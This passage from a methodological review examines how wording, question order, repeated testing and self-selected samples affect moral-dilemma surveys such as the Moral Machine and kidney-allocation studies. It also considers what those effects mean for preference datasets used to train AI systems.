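Researchers also end the same dilemma with different questions, such as "Is it acceptable to...?" and "Would you...?". *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* suggests that these questions may draw on different psychological processes. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* provides some evidence for this by comparing answers to classic dilemmas with and without the background story. The story made people more willing to choose the sacrifice but had no effect on whether they judged it acceptable. This is probably because the story presents the sacrifice as certain to work and the only way to save the group.

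Studies disagree on whether people seem more willing to sacrifice someone when asked what they would do or when asked what is acceptable. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) asked English and Chinese participants how likely they were to sacrifice one person for five. Participants gave lower answers to this question than when estimating how acceptable the act was, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. This may be because Jiang and Harvey measured acceptability by asking how many people out of 100 would accept the choice, which is a question about other people's views.

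Changing a single adjective seems to matter less. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) asked people whether the conduct in 15 short stories was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". People judged the conduct more harshly when the question used "wrong" or "inappropriate", but the differences were small.

Showing two acts together instead of one at a time is a larger change. *Moral preference reversals* compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People rated the direct killing worse when they judged each act separately, but rated the indirect killing worse when they saw the two side by side. Annotators of labelled text usually judge one description at a time, while the Moral Machine always showed two outcomes, so the two types of dataset could rank the same pair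 of acts differently even if their respondents had the same values.

### Who acts and who is in danger

In a classic trolley dilemma, saving more people always requires acting. As *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* explains, a person who refuses to act may care less about how many people are saved or may dislike causing harm by acting. The Moral Machine separated these motives by randomizing which group would die if the car stayed on course, and found only a slight preference for staying.

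Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, tested the same feature with pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. A car had to kill either one pedestrian or its one passenger. In one version it was heading for the pedestrian, and in the other for a barrier that would kill the passenger. Reversing the car's path made no significant difference to how many people sacrificed the pedestrian (odds ratio 0.87, 95% interval 0.66 to 1.16). The estimate is not very precise, because if 30% sacrificed the pedestrian in one version, the interval allows for anything from 22% to 33% in the other.

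Frank and colleagues also told people whose perspective to imagine. Of those who imagined being the pedestrian, 22.8% chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 30.7% of onlookers and 32.4% of those who imagined being the passenger. People favoured themselves a little, but most of those who imagined being the passenger still chose to sacrifice the passenger.

Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, found a clearer effect among 325 people, most of them young women in Germany. Each judged 16 scenes with one passenger and one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Answers from the pedestrian's and passenger's viewpoints differed with an effect size w of 0.26, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. Answers from an onlooker's viewpoint were closer to the pedestrian's (0.09) than to the passenger's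 (0.17). As the number of pedestrians grew, a majority from every viewpoint came to prefer sacrificing the passenger.

The November 2021 survey that offered "no preference" found no clear effect of viewpoint, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the survey's design. It is also debatable whether viewpoint is a framing effect, because it changes the respondent's stake in the same crash, and a passenger who wants to live is reporting a real interest. Demaree-Cotton makes the related point that people know their own motives and abilities when a question is about "you", but have to guess at Jim's when it is about "Jim".

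### Judging a person, a robot or its engineers

Rewording a moral question can also change what respondents are judging. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave each of 1,002 adults in the United States one of four versions of a story about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. All four will die unless the train is diverted to a side rail, where it will kill one other miner.

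| What participants judged | Permissible | Should be done |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman diverting the train | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| An advanced robot diverting it | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers programming the robot to divert it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the plain robot about equally; the 5.6-point gap on "should" could easily be chance. Support was lower when the scenario included the engineers. On "should", the programmed robot scored 10.4 points below the plain robot and the engineers scored 13.4 points below it, both statistically significant differences. Neither the programmed robot nor the engineers differed significantly from the repairman. Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter rules when they can see the human design behind a machine. The comparison with the plain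 robot supports this conclusion better than the comparison with the repairman does.

The lower figure for the engineers may well reflect a real view. A repairman makes one decision in an emergency, whereas engineers who program a robot set a rule for every future case, and a person can consistently accept the decision and reject the rule. Chen and Xie suggest both this explanation and another, that people object to leaving such decisions to a machine. In the participants' comments, which a language model sorted by theme, 12.4% of those who read about the programmed robot objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 5.6% of those who judged the engineers. The objection to machines therefore seems to explain the result for the programmed robot better than the result for the engineers.

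Describing the robot as programmed is closer to an ordinary framing effect. Every robot has been programmed by somebody, so the description adds little information, yet it lowered support by about ten points. It may, however, have corrected an impression that an "advanced state-of-the-art" robot makes its own decisions.

In the same experiment, 89 (27%) of the 333 people who called diverting the train impermissible also said that it should be done. Chen and Xie suggest that these people saw the sacrifice as both wrong and necessary. A model trained only on answers about whether the act was permissible would misstate what these people wanted to happen.

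The Moral Machine website asked what the car should do, while its critics Bigman and Gray asked how people wanted cars to be programmed. This change of question may explain part of the difference between their results, in addition to the equal-treatment option and its wording.

### Unstable views or different information?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who co-wrote the meta-analysis, argues that framing effects count against trusting moral intuitions. If a person approves of an act under one description and condemns it under an equivalent one, at least one judgment is wrong. Intuitions that often conflict in this way are unreliable, even if nobody knows which judgment is wrong.

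Other researchers reply that the descriptions are often not equivalent to the people who read them. The disease problem gives both possible outcomes of the gamble, but it describes the certain program only by the 200 people saved or only by the 400 who die. A reader might take the first description to mean that at least 200 will be saved and the second to mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading, it is sensible to choose the certain program in the first version and the gamble in the second. Researchers can test this explanation by stating in both versions that 200 people are saved and the other 400 die. If people were filling in missing information, the reversal should disappear.

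McDonald and colleagues answer that critics would have to show this case by case, and that a shift between truly equivalent descriptions would still be a sign of unreliability. Missing information is a harder explanation to defend for the different answers to the "save" and "kill" versions of the trolley problem, because participants in both know that five people will live and one will die. The information account is strongest for Chen and Xie's engineers, because the two groups were openly judging different things.

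Researchers also disagree about how much instability would matter. The philosopher Joshua May holds that framing changes only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) reject those estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* and argue that framing would be a problem for moral beliefs even if the estimates were right.

The two explanations have different consequences for a moral preference dataset. If people have no stable view of the disease programs, there is no true level of support for a model to learn. If they take the two descriptions to mean different things, 72% and 22% are correct answers to different questions. In either case, averaging them to 47% would not recover a true level of support.

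### What one wording can support

Visitors to the Moral Machine all answered the same question, apart from translation. Such data can be used to predict how similar people would answer that question again, and to compare attributes if the wording affects both sides equally. The site marked every death with a skull, whichever group died, so the emphasis on killing probably cancels out when visitors choose between young and old. It may not cancel out when they choose between staying and swerving, because "kill" wording makes people less willing to intervene.

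A single wording gives much weaker support for claims about how many people hold a view, because another reasonable wording might produce a different figure and the data contain no estimate of the difference. The averages from the meta-analysis give a rough idea of how large that difference could be, although they come mostly from disease problems. The corrected average shift of about 9 points would be enough to reverse the Moral Machine's preferences for pedestrians over passengers (55%) and for staying over swerving (53%). The preference for the young (74.5%) would remain even after the uncorrected shift of 20 points.

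Researchers can find some wording problems before collecting data by asking a few respondents how they understand the question, but this seems to be rare. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI and found that 38 had no feedback from participants at the design stage.

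## Do people give the same moral answer in a different order or on a different day?

In a moral survey, an earlier question can change how people judge a later one. Researchers call this an order effect, a term that also covers changes due to the order of the answer options. Most experiments on moral order effects use two trolley cases. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway train onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of several. In Push, someone saves the group by pushing a heavy person off a footbridge into the train's path. Most people approve of the first act and disapprove of the second.

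### Trolley cases in two orders

In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) gave 50 people in Göttingen five versions of a story in which a train is about to kill three railway workers. In each version, an employee can save the workers only by killing one stranger. The versions ranged in small steps from Push to Switch. Half of the participants started with Push and half with Switch, and they rated whether the employee should act on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely").

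| Case judged | Average rating, starting with Switch | Average rating, starting with Push |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 4.08 | 2.68 |
| Push | 2.16 | 2.16 |

When the Switch case came first, 17 of 25 people agreed that Karl should divert the train, but only 8 of 25 agreed when it came last.

Early disapproval lasted through the session more often than early approval did. Of the 20 people who started by disapproving of Push, only three approved of Switch when they reached it. Of the 17 who started by approving of Switch, 11 disapproved of Push when they reached it.

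With 25 people per order, the size of the effect is uncertain. The gradual steps between cases were also meant to make the effect as large as possible. Wiegmann and colleagues review an earlier experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello that used only Switch and Push and found a smaller shift. In that experiment, 94% of people accepted diverting the train when they judged that case first, and 78% accepted it when they judged it after Push. Acceptance of Push was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

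Expertise in philosophy does little to reduce order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), professional philosophers showed order effects about as large as those in two comparison groups. The follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They rated Switch and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switch's average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from the good side of the scale to the bad side. Push's average changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The share of people who gave Push and Switch the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and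 45% when Push came first.

Half of these participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but their order effects were no smaller. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a later study in which moral philosophers had an advantage over laypeople in some cases but still showed bias in others.

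Order may also affect the general principles that people endorse afterwards. The 2012 experiment ended with a question about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing them as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why Push is worse than Switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed it if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. The follow-up did not reproduce this result (59% with Switch first, 62% with Push first), so the evidence is much stronger for shifts in judgments about cases than for shifts in principles. A possible effect on principles still matters for surveys that ask about general views after a series of dilemmas, as the Moral Machine did with its sliders.

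### Why the influence runs mostly one way

Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who rejects Push first may think "you must not kill an innocent person", which also rules out diverting the train in Switch. Someone who approves of Switch first needs no principle, and so has none to apply to Push.

Emotion may also contribute. Pushing somebody to their death provokes a strong reaction that earlier questions can hardly change, while throwing a switch provokes a weaker one. However, *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* reports order effects without emotional engagement, so emotion is probably not the whole explanation. The paper also reports order effects in both directions, which no theory yet explains.

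Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) propose that a dilemma highlights one part of its causal structure, and that people look for the same part in the next dilemma. Push highlights the path from the act to the victim's death, and people who read Switch next can find such a path there too. Switch highlights the path from the act to the rescue. In Push that path runs through the victim's death, so people who look for it also see that the act kills someone.

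An order effect may come from learning rather than from a mistake. Someone who has just judged Push may notice for the first time that throwing the switch also kills an innocent person, and then give a better-considered answer. This explanation is less plausible for the philosophers in the 2015 study, because 77% of them already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, and this group's answers shifted as much as the others'.

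Shuffling the order of questions has limited use when one case influences another but not the reverse. Shuffling which option appears on the left stops a habit of clicking left from favouring either option, but no opposite effect cancels the influence of Push on Switch. Averaging the two orders in the Göttingen experiment gives Switch a rating of 3.38, just on the disagreeing side of the scale. Yet when Wiegmann and colleagues gave the case on its own to 20 other students, the average was 4.45. A researcher who wants to know what people think of a case in isolation has to ask about it first or on its own.

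### Question order, screen order and fatigue

A person's judgment on one dilemma can carry over to the next, whereas a tendency to favour the option on the left or at the top of the screen can affect even the first answer. Fatigue is a separate effect that depends on how many questions a person has answered, regardless of which ones. It probably makes answers more random, like the slips in the drug example, and so moves results towards an even split.

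If every respondent gets the questions in the same order, fatigue mainly affects the last answers, and a researcher could mistake it for weaker preferences on those topics. Shuffling the questions spreads the fatigue evenly across them but does not remove it. Faster answers are not a reliable sign of fatigue, because people can also speed up as they get used to the format. This probably explains why the median time in the 2015 study fell from 49 seconds on the first trolley case to 34 on the second.

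The Moral Machine's average effects were similar at all 13 positions in a session, so neither carry-over from earlier dilemmas nor fatigue can have changed them much. But comparing averages could miss carry-over between particular dilemmas if shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. The sessions were also short, so the result is weak evidence about crowdworkers who label long batches of text.

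### The same dilemma a week later

Even with the wording and order fixed, people may answer differently on another day. Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured it in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* using six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five. They recruited 461 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, and analysed the 288 who came back after six to eight days and passed an attention check both times. Each person saw the same dilemmas in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed, so question order cannot explain the changes in their answers.

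Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, with an average of 14%. About another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. More than half (54%) switched sides on at least one of the six dilemmas.

Random slips could produce this much switching even if nobody changed their mind. A slip rate of about 7.6% would give the 14% seen here, by the same calculation as in the drug example (2 × 0.076 × 0.924 = 0.14).

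Alternatively, people may have thought about the dilemmas during the week and changed their minds for good reasons. Such changes should last, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same questions a third time, with 241 people in the analysis. Those who had switched sides between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching in the third as those who hadn't. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on any of them, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the switches between the first two rounds.

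Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that people's moral judgments may be steadier than their survey answers, because participants may not take invented dilemmas seriously. A model trained on the survey would still learn from the less stable answers. The instability does not seem limited to trolley cases. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared dilemmas with two standard questionnaires about general moral views and found similar stability on three measures.

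### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

Most surveys used to train AI systems have people choose between two options, such as two patients, rather than judge whether somebody should act, as in a sacrificial dilemma. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how stable these choices are by having people repeatedly decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

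Participants in the two studies came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each was to complete ten sessions of 60 scenarios each, on five days a week for two weeks. In Study One, the patients differed in years of life gained from the transplant, child dependents, past alcohol consumption and serious crimes. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work after the transplant and obesity.

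Most scenarios combined these features at random. Two in each session were attention checks, in which one patient would lose years of life from the transplant. Six scenarios appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two, so a participant in Study Two could answer the same one up to 20 times. Boerstler and colleagues expected nearly everyone to agree on three of the six and people to be divided on the other three.

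In one of the divisive comparisons, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese. Respondents chose the first patient 52.9% of the time.

The study measured stability as the share of a person's answers that favored the patient they chose more often. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because the tosses rarely come out exactly even.

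| Comparison in Study Two | More popular patient's share | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial comparisons | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First controversial comparison | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second controversial comparison (the example above) | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third controversial comparison | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Only 5 of the 52 participants analysed in Study Two were perfectly stable on all six comparisons. In Study One, two of the three comparisons meant to be controversial turned out not to be, with about 92% of choices going to one patient. Stability on the third was 89.7%.

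These percentages are not directly comparable with the 8% to 20% in the sacrificial dilemmas, which count people whose answers differed between two occasions. A person who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If we allow for how much stability varied between participants, the three controversial kidney comparisons imply that a person's answers would differ on about 17% to 20% of such pairs, near the top of the range for the sacrificial dilemmas.

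The near-even vote in the example still reflects real disagreement. If everyone had been wavering, average stability would have been close to the 59% expected from coin tosses, but it was 86.4%.

The researchers shuffled which patient was on the left and the order of the features, partly so that participants would not recognise the repeated comparisons. Someone who always clicked left would therefore choose each patient about half the time and look unstable. In the drug example, where the sides stayed fixed, the same habit looked perfectly consistent. The stability scores therefore reflect sensitivity to layout as well as day-to-day changes.

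Only 17 of the 30 people in Study One and 29 of the 82 in Study Two answered all 600 questions. Boerstler and colleagues analysed everyone who answered at least 300, which left 19 and 52 people, and removed sessions with a failed attention check. The people who remained were probably more careful than a typical visitor to a survey website, so the results may overstate how stable ordinary respondents' answers are. Participants could also have answered more consistently because they remembered their earlier answers.

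Small samples add uncertainty, particularly in Study One, and six repeated comparisons cannot represent moral questions in general. The participants were mostly in the United States and had no stake in the outcome. Doctors or kidney patients might answer more or less consistently.

### Slow answers and close calls

Carelessness does not seem to explain the switching. After each choice in Study Two, participants had to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Excluding quick answers did not raise average stability, which was 93.1% across all repeated comparisons and 92.1% among answers that took at least nine seconds.

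In all three controversial comparisons, people took longer when they went against their usual choice, with a median of eight seconds compared with six for their other answers. Removing fast responses from a dataset may therefore leave most of the instability in place. Boerstler and colleagues discarded exceptionally slow answers, which may have raised the measured stability slightly.

Stability depended less on how many features the two patients differed on than on how closely matched they were. One uncontroversial pair differed on all five features, as the controversial pairs did, yet its stability was 99%. To measure closeness, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and compared the two patients' scores. Answers were more stable when the scores were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54 on the controversial comparisons (1 would be a perfect correlation).

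This is what a random utility model predicts, because a small random error can reverse a close decision but not a clear one. But the correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because the repeated comparisons made up a fifth of the answers used to fit the Study Two models. When a person gave different answers to the same pair, those answers also moved the pair's fitted scores closer together.

Close comparisons are also the most useful for fitting a model. If nearly everyone gives the kidney to a patient who would gain 20 years over one who would gain five, their answers reveal little about how they would trade years of life against time on the waiting list. Answers to close comparisons show where a person's preference changes from one patient to the other, but these are the answers most likely to change if the person is asked again.

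Boerstler and colleagues note that some of the people who switched may have been indifferent. Someone who regards two patients as equally deserving can choose either one without any change in values. Others may have had no view at all, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Repeating the question shows that people switch but cannot distinguish these cases. An option to flip a coin, as in the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues, would at least have let indifferent participants say so.

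### A separate model for each session

The six repeated comparisons cover only a small part of what participants judged. To use the rest, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session. They used every model to predict the choice between all possible pairs of patients (6,561 pairs in Study One and 5.76 million in Study Two), then counted how often two models predicted the same choice. The table gives the averages for random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

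| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two sessions of a simulated person with a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Two different people, each model trained on all of that person's sessions | 75.2% | 73.4% |

So a decision aid trained on a person's answers from one day would disagree with one trained on another day's answers in about a fifth of possible cases. Part of this disagreement comes from having only about 60 answers per model. To find out how much, the researchers simulated people who always followed the same rule. In Study Two, the simulated person gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, then broke ties by elderly dependents, then by years gained, and so on. Models of these simulated people still disagreed in 11% to 12% of cases, which is seven to nine percentage points lower than for the real participants.

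Boerstler and colleagues take this gap as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But the simulated people never made an error, so the gap could also come from people whose values stayed fixed but who answered close calls differently from one session to the next. The models fitted to their answers would then differ too. Simulating people with fixed values and a realistic rate of random error would have better tested whether the values themselves had changed.

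The researchers were also surprised that two models of the same person agreed only about six percentage points more often than models of two different people. This comparison is not quite fair, because each same-person model used a single session, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. The latter had up to ten times as much data and therefore less random error. With equal amounts of data, the gap would probably have been larger.

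## Whose answers are in the data, and does size make up for who is missing?

In the kidney experiments, models of two different people gave different answers in about a quarter of cases, so a dataset's totals depend on who answered. The Moral Machine's respondents are only the people who chose to visit the site.

### The Moral Machine's respondents

In October 2016, four months after the launch, the site added the optional survey with the nine sliders. The survey also asked about age, gender, income, education, and religious and political views. Awad and colleagues analysed the answers of 492,921 users, about one respondent in five. Of these, 70% were men and 28% were women. Most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. People without internet access are missing altogether, so comparing visitors to the site cannot show how they would have answered.

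Of the other four fifths, some visited before the survey existed, some left before finishing the 13 dilemmas, and others finished but declined the survey. The site recorded their choices, device type and rough location, but not their age, sex or education. The 70% therefore describes only visitors who chose to take the survey, and the figure for all visitors could be higher or lower.

Awad and colleagues recomputed the nine average effects using only the sessions that ended in a completed survey, and all nine kept their direction and order. This is good evidence that survey takers judged the dilemmas like other visitors, but it is not evidence about people who never visited.

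Personal characteristics also made little difference to the answers. In a regression with all six characteristics, every coefficient was below 0.1. Gender had one of the largest, at 0.06: men were about 6 percentage points less likely than women to spare the female characters. Raising the proportion of women in the sample from 28% to 50% would therefore add only about 1.3 points to the share of dilemmas in which women survive (0.22 × 6).

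### A check against United States population figures

Awad and colleagues tested the effect of such imbalances in the United States, where their respondents were younger than the population and more often male. They sorted the respondents into 300 cells by six age bands, two sexes, five income bands and five levels of education. They did the same with 15 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, then weighted the respondents so that each cell's share of the sample matched its share of the population. If a cell holds 2% of Americans but only 0.5% of respondents, each answer in it counts four times.

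Twenty cells had no Moral Machine respondents, so the researchers dropped them, removing less than 4% of the population. After weighting, only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. The five strongest effects changed little and kept their order.

The main American results don't come from having too many young men. This is unsurprising, because reweighting by characteristics that barely affect the answers cannot change the totals much. Differences that the survey did not measure are a bigger worry. For example, among women aged 55 to 64 with a high school diploma and an income between $25,000 and $50,000, weighting gives more influence to the few who visited a website about self-driving cars, on the assumption that they think like the many who didn't. Awad and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that the check covers only one of the 130 countries in their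 analysis.

Their other defence is that the sample may be close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars and likely to adopt them first. There is no census of such people, so it is hard to check whether, say, 28% of them are women. This population is also a doubtful choice, because the cars might hit pedestrians who will never buy one. Awad and colleagues themselves advise policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what society prefers.

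### People who played more than once

Visitors could play as many sessions as they liked. The 39.61 million decisions average about 17 per respondent, a little more than one session of 13, but a few users could have played far more than that. Suppose 90 people play once and spare the younger group 70% of the time, while another ten play ten sessions each and spare it 90% of the time. The average over people is 72%, but the average over sessions is 80.5% because the ten frequent players supply 100 of the 190 sessions.

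Awad and colleagues calculated standard errors that account for similarity among one person's answers, but this corrects only the stated precision. To check for bias, they repeated the analysis using only each user's first complete session. This gives each included user equal weight and removes answers people gave after seeing a summary of their own choices. The nine effects again kept their direction and order. But this version leaves out everyone who never finished a session, and those people may have different views.

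Countries with more respondents also count for more in the worldwide averages. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the number per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Weighting countries equally would make Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting them by population would let a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues consider all three options defensible and open to criticism.

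### How a small correlation can outweigh a large sample

All these checks rely on characteristics that somebody recorded. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the total error from self-selection, whatever its cause:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the sample average minus the population average, and f is the fraction of the population that took part. Across the whole population, σ is the standard deviation of the answers and ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer.

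In the derivation, each person has an answer G and a number R, which is 1 if they took part and 0 if they did not.

1. The sample average is the population average of R × G, divided by the population average of R, which is f.
2. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f.
3. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives √((1 − f) / f).

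Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 600 people would give the last dose of a drug to a younger patient and 400 to an older one. A survey gets answers from 66 of the 600 (11%) and 34 of the 400 (8.5%), so it finds 66% support for the younger patient, which is six points too high. Here f is 0.1, so the middle term is 3. The standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, and the correlation is 0.041. Multiplying the three gives 0.06, so a correlation that most researchers would ignore moves the result by six points.

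The formula is exact and needs no assumption about why people took part, but it requires the recorded answers to be correct. Any effects of forced choice, wording or order are therefore additional.

Meng also converts the error into an equivalent random sample. A random sample of n people typically misses by about σ / √n. Setting this equal to the error from self-selection gives

n = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

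Suppose 1.3 million people from a population of three billion answer a moral survey, and the correlation is 0.005. Then f, the fraction of the population that answered, is 0.000433, and the survey is as accurate as a random sample of 0.000433 / 0.000025, or about 17 people. With the Moral Machine's full 2.3 million respondents, the figure would be 31.

The correlation of 0.005 and the population of three billion are both assumptions. The correlation can't be measured from the survey alone, because the survey has no data on people who didn't take part. The figure of 0.005 comes from Meng's analysis of a large online survey about the 2016 US presidential election, where the official result later revealed the error. The correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. It was negative because Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. Meng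 calculates that with this correlation, an estimate based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

The next table varies the correlation for the survey of 1.3 million, using a yes-or-no question on which the population is evenly split.

| Assumed correlation | Share answering "yes" in the survey (true share 50%) | Chance of taking part, "yes" side relative to "no" side | Equivalent random sample |
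|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 51.2% | 1.05 times | 1,730 |
| 0.001 | 52.4% | 1.10 times | 430 |
| 0.002 | 54.8% | 1.21 times | 108 |
| 0.005 | 62.0% | 1.63 times | 17 |
| 0.01 | 74.0% | 2.85 times | 4 |

The third column is easier to judge than the correlation. When 1% of a population takes part, a correlation of 0.005 requires only that about 1.05% of people with one view and 0.95% of people with the other participate. When 0.04% takes part, the same correlation requires people with one view to be 1.6 times as likely to participate as people with the other. At that rate, the correlation could not exceed 0.021 even if every respondent held the same view, so 0.005 is about a quarter of the maximum.

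Whether a ratio of 1.6 is plausible for the Moral Machine depends on how strongly the traits that drew people to the site also affected their answers. Men outnumbered women by 2.5 to one among the survey takers, so the site clearly attracted some people much more than others. But men and women gave similar answers, so this imbalance shifted the result by 1.3 points, which roughly matches the first row. A larger error would need some unmeasured trait, such as a taste for moral puzzles, that affects both whether people visit the site and how they answer.

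An error of 12 points would be enough to erase the four weakest preferences in the Moral Machine data (for the fit, for women, for pedestrians and for staying on course), but not the preference for the young. An error of 2.4 points would erase none of them.

If twice as many people took part in the same proportions, the estimate from the survey in the fourth row would still be 62%, with an even smaller margin of error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

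### Large surveys that missed the vaccination rate

There is no official count of moral views to compare with the Moral Machine, but health authorities did record COVID-19 vaccine doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official share of American adults who had received at least one dose.

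| Survey | Responses | Recruitment | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | invitations in the Facebook news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | emails and texts to randomly selected households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | a panel recruited by mail from random addresses, with tablets for people who were offline | 4 points |

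In April 2021, the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey was the only one whose margins of error usually contained the official figure, which they did in 10 of its 11 waves.

The Facebook survey was not weighted by education or race, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The Census survey was weighted by both, as well as by age and sex, but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. The Moral Machine's American check balanced age, sex, income and education, so its reassuring result does not rule out a large error.

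Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found the same problem in India. A Facebook survey with about 25,000 responses a week overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average and was typically only as accurate as a random sample of two people. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people still overestimated it by 14 points, so a small, carefully designed survey can also be badly wrong. The correlation in the Indian Facebook survey was only about half that in the American one (0.0040 against 0.0079), but the error was much larger because the survey reached a far smaller fraction of the population.

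Such errors also occurred outside giant social media surveys. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared estimates from 34 surveys in Germany with the official vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59. Twenty-nine differed significantly from the official figure, and the median error was 9.8 percentage points.

Vaccination may be unusually hard to survey accurately, since people who trust health authorities are probably also more willing to answer health surveys. The link between moral views and visiting the Moral Machine could be weaker. The two-answer version of Bigman and Gray's survey is the closest thing to an outside check. Its roughly representative panels showed the same preferences as the Moral Machine's visitors. This supports the direction of the Moral Machine's results, but the questions differed too much to confirm how strong the preferences are.

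Yang and colleagues also found that a survey can measure a change or a gap between groups much more accurately than an overall rate. The American Facebook survey was typically as accurate as a random sample of 15 people for the vaccination rate, but as accurate as one of about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next. It put the gap between women and men at 5 points, when the official figure was 7. If a survey overstates vaccination by similar amounts for both sexes, subtracting one rate from the other removes most of the error.

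The Moral Machine's comparisons between male and female respondents may benefit in the same way. Its AMCEs do not, even though each is a difference between two probabilities. If people who want to save the young are more likely to visit the site, the young survive too often in the data and the old too rarely. Because these errors have opposite signs, subtracting one probability from the other produces an error as large as both combined. Comparisons between countries are also less reliable, because the site may have attracted different kinds of people in each country.

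### Recruitment for language model datasets

Collections of ratings of chatbot replies are much smaller than the Moral Machine, and their recruitment varies widely. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many of these judgments come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes within the developer's own organization. Several public datasets have tried to broaden the pool. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited paid workers from many countries through Prolific. Meta's Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), recruited through the polling company YouGov. *PLURAL* (2026) generated its comparisons from existing survey answers rather than recruiting new people to supply preferences.

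| Dataset | Size | Source of the answers | Coverage and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer project described in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* | over 13,000 people | online volunteers | 35 languages, but half the data in English; 89.1% of annotators male, median age 26 |
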